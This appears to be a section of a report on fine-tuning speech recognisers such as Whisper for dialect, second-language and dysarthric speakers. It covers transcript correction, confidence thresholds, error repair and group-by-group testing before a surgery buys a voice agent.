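A developer starts with a recogniser already trained on a large general collection, then divides the new recordings and their correct transcripts into three sets. The recogniser processes the first set in small batches. After each batch, the training software measures the probability the recogniser assigned to the correct words and adjusts the recogniser's internal numbers, called weights, to raise that probability.

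The developer regularly checks the error rate on the second set and stops training when the rate no longer falls, because continuing may only teach the recogniser to memorise the first set. Finally, the developer compares the errors of the original and fine-tuned versions on the third set, which played no part in the training.

A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) gives the formula:

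W′ = W + BA

W is a grid of original weights, and B and A are two much smaller grids. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With the paper's setting of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the developer trains only 32,000 numbers.

Fine-tuning can also make a recogniser worse. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), Whisper improved for about one pass through the recordings, then began to hallucinate and repeat itself. The researchers had made the correction too strong, and reducing it to a tenth of its original strength solved the problem.

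### Gains and losses for different speakers

Google tried fine-tuning a speech recogniser on African American English before the Howard recordings existed. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, trained software on a small set of interviews and YouTube videos to identify the variety. They used it, with rough location data, to select more than eight million voice searches. They then fine-tuned a small recogniser on these searches, using transcripts produced by a larger one. The table shows the smaller recogniser's word error rates.

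| Training | African American English | Mainstream American English | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| First attempt | 6.2% | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Final version, with smaller adjustments | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Searches from the South only | 6.1% | 5.5% | 0.6 |

The final version helped speakers of African American English without making the recogniser worse for mainstream speakers. Training only on searches from the South produced the smallest gap, but both groups had more errors than with the final version. The gap narrowed partly because mainstream speakers lost accuracy, so a buyer needs to see each group's error rate as well as the gap. In a second test, on searches from large cities, the final version cut the error rate for African American English from 6.6% to 6.4% and raised the mainstream rate from 4.3% to 4.4%.

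The same software selected the training and test recordings, so the results may not apply to African American English that the software failed to identify. The larger recogniser may also have made some of the errors the researchers wanted to remove.

Developers can also train a recogniser on large amounts of untranscribed speech, which is much cheaper to obtain than transcribed speech. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, tested four systems built this way. Their average error rate was 44% for African American English and 32% for mainstream American English, compared with 75% and 65% for a system without this training. The mainstream speakers benefited more, but they had also recorded their speech in a soundproofed booth, which may account for some of the gap.

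Fine-tuning has produced larger gains for second-language speakers. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the average error, so a recogniser can score well by improving mainly for the largest groups. An alternative called Group-DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the worst results. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on 26 accent groups from the Edinburgh recordings.

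| Whisper (large version) | Average error rate | Gap between best and worst accent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 |
| Group-DRO alone | 33.3% | 37.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning combined with three fairness methods | 24.1% | 30.8 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The combined method lowered the average error a little further but did not narrow the gap. With Meta's SeamlessM4T, it helped speakers with almost all accents, but not those with Urdu or Indian English accents. The study does not report whether either recogniser got worse for speakers outside the collection.

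Some of the largest reductions in errors are for individuals with speech disabilities. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) adapted Whisper to a person with dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. With 1.4 hours of that person's recordings, the error rate on sentences read aloud fell from 128.4% to 15.8%. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), customising a system with 765 sentences from one man, Paulo, reduced the error rate from 30.4% to 12.4%.

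A personal speech recogniser suits someone's own phone or computer. To use one, a surgery would have to identify each caller and load the right version, so it would be much simpler to put the person on the list of callers who go straight to staff.

A recogniser on a public telephone line must handle speakers it was not trained on. In a competition described in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), teams fine-tuned publicly available recognisers on recordings of people with speech disabilities, and errors fell substantially for new speakers too. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry to the next competition. The team's best system got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 15.3% for the organisers' standard system. Among new speakers, fine-tuning gave the largest improvement to those whose speech ordinary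 recognisers transcribed least accurately.

A system can still perform much worse on the kind of speech a surgery receives than its average error rate suggests. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Whisper had an overall error rate of 10.7%. For people with the most severe impairments, the rate was 7.9% on commands to a digital assistant but 30.5% on spontaneous speech, which is closer to how a patient explains a symptom.

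Fine-tuning does not always help the worst-served group most. Davudova (2025), in *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, fine-tuned Whisper on single words spoken by stroke patients and healthy older adults. Errors fell by 71% for the patients and 88% for the healthy adults, so the patients had a larger share of the remaining errors. The fine-tuned model also did poorly on a different collection of impaired speech.

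### Correcting a transcript from context

A language model can correct a transcript after the recogniser has finished. For example, if the transcript reads "I need more war fern tablets", the model can use the word "tablets", and perhaps a list of the patient's medicines, to change "war fern" to "warfarin".

A language model used to correct transcripts can replace a correct but unusual answer. If a patient says "I take my blood pressure tablets every other day", the model might change this to "every day", because that is more common. It might also change "I ain't took my insulin" to "I haven't taken my insulin", which keeps the meaning but loses the patient's wording, or to "I took my insulin", which reverses the meaning. A model that works only from the text cannot check the recording to find out what the patient said.

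These examples are invented, but recognisers already make similar changes to dialect. The four systems that Chang and colleagues tested added "-s" to words 1,268 times in interviews with speakers of African American English, who often leave out that ending, as in "she walk". The researchers describe this as normalising the speech towards mainstream American English.

Ginjala and colleagues found that recognisers built around a language model did not generally widen the racial gap. With one of them, Granite-Speech-8B, the worst-served ethnic group had 2.3 times the error rate of the best-served group, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 times for three versions of Whisper. But these overall error rates do not show whether the models replace dialect grammar. The study also did not test using a separate model to correct the transcript afterwards.

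A service that uses a model to correct transcripts can reduce the risk of wrong corrections by keeping the original transcript beside the corrected one and marking every change. It can also require the caller's confirmation before the model changes a number, the name of a medicine or a negation.

### Confirmation questions and confidence thresholds

Many recognisers give each word or phrase a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. If the score is above a threshold the organisation has chosen, the voice agent continues. Otherwise, it asks the caller to confirm or repeat the answer.

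In the constructed example below, 100 callers in group A and 100 in group B each name a medicine. The recogniser gets 90 names right in group A and 70 in group B. The table compares a lenient threshold with a strict one.

| Result | Group A, lenient | Group A, strict | Group B, lenient | Group B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong names accepted | 6 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong names caught | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
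| Right names questioned | 4 | 15 | 8 | 28 |
| Callers asked to repeat | 8 | 23 | 20 | 52 |

The strict threshold accepts two-thirds fewer wrong names in both groups. But it makes 52 callers in group B repeat themselves, compared with 23 in group A, and the recogniser had already got the name right for 28 of those 52. If the recogniser makes errors at the same rate on the second attempt, it will get the name wrong for about 16 of the 52 in group B, compared with about 2 of the 23 in group A.

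A surgery could use a strict confidence threshold for medicine names, where an error is dangerous, and a lenient one for preferred appointment times. It could also transfer callers to a receptionist after one failed repeat, so that a strict threshold does not leave them repeating themselves over and over.

Confidence scores may be less reliable for some groups. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* argues that someone who mixes Swahili and English may get low scores, though the paper does not measure this. Scores that are too low make people repeat themselves needlessly, and scores that are too high let errors through. A supplier can check the scores by taking phrases scored at, say, 80% and counting what share are correct for each group.

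Answering a yes-or-no question such as "You need more amlodipine, is that right?" takes callers less effort than repeating the whole request. But recognisers often miss very short answers, and some callers may say "yes" without fully understanding the question. Letting callers press 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no" would solve only the first problem.

### Repairing a failed exchange

The people Wenzel and Kaufman interviewed wanted quicker ways to correct an assistant's errors. If an assistant understands a request for a lunch reminder but misses the time, it could ask "For what time should I set the lunch reminder?" instead of making the user start again. It could also offer a choice, such as 10 a.m. or 10 p.m. One participant, whose assistant always treated his mixed-language requests as English, suggested that it offer to switch to his regional language.

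From these interviews and earlier psychological research, Wenzel and Kaufman developed several recommendations:

- The assistant should take the blame, by apologising or explaining what it failed to do, and never suggest that the user spoke badly.
- Developers should add more names from different cultures and adapt messages to cultural expectations.
- The assistant should occasionally affirm something positive about the user that is unrelated to the misunderstanding, such as their taste in music. Praising their ethnicity or language could make the harm worse.
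- Messages should be brief, and affirmations should not follow every error.

Wenzel and Kaufman had not tested these strategies and called for an experiment comparing conversations that use them with similar conversations that do not. They cited earlier studies in which people rated assistants more favourably when the assistants apologised or corrected their own mistakes, but those studies did not focus on minoritised speakers.

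Having the system take the blame for an error is the most promising of these ideas for a doctor's surgery or benefits agency, because so many people blame their own speech. An apology such as "Sorry, I missed the name of the medicine" is short and makes clear what the caller needs to repeat. Compliments are less suitable because some participants found the idea of personal praise from a company's product insincere or intrusive, and a caller in pain would have to wait for it to finish.

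Longer pauses between turns give people more time to answer. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research in which non-native speakers appreciated these pauses, but native speakers found them disruptive. At the start of a call, a service could let people choose a slower conversation, preferably by pressing a key.

### Testing before purchase

A buyer needs to know whether callers get what they rang for, and word error rate does not measure this. The buyer should record at least three results separately for each group of callers.

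| Measure | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Completed requests | Calls in which the right request reaches staff or the booking system with every important detail correct | Counting every call that the agent answers |
| Abandoned calls | Calls in which the caller hangs up before getting what they need | Leaving out people who hang up after an irrelevant answer |
| Time to a human | Time from the caller's first request for a person, or first failed exchange, until a person speaks to them | Counting an accepted callback as no wait |

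The groups should reflect the people who use the service. For a surgery in Doncaster, they might include people with strong local accents, second-language speakers, older patients and people with speech disabilities, along with callers whose speech is usually recognised accurately. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* also recommends counting corrections, refusals and callers who opt out, and having members of each language community judge the results.

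Testers should receive a goal, such as renewing a prescription, and choose their own words. The supplier should not see the tasks in advance. Nguyen and colleagues found that their recogniser got 2.6% of characters wrong in sentences that had appeared in its training data, compared with 6.4% in new ones. Whether the sentence was in the training data made more difference than whether the speaker was. A demonstration that uses the supplier's own phrases could therefore make the product look much better than it is.

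The test must also use the exact version that will answer the calls. Developers sometimes prune a model, removing parts of it to make it faster and cheaper to run. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), error rates were highest for Black speakers at every model size and level of pruning. Results from a full-sized model may not apply to the smaller one that a supplier installs, and a later update could change the results again.

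Small tests are unreliable. If 16 of 20 callers in a group complete their requests, the completion rate is 80%, but the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. If 160 of 200 complete them, the margin is about 6 points. A single surgery would struggle to recruit 200 people from each group, but a regional health body could run one test for many surgeries and publish the results.

Paid testers are also less likely than patients to hang up, so a buyer needs a pilot with real callers to measure how often people abandon calls. During the pilot, the surgery should keep an ordinary route to reception open and contact a sample of people who hung up. It should also collect the same three measures for its existing telephone service. The contract can then set a minimum completion rate for each group and require the supplier to repeat the test after every major update.
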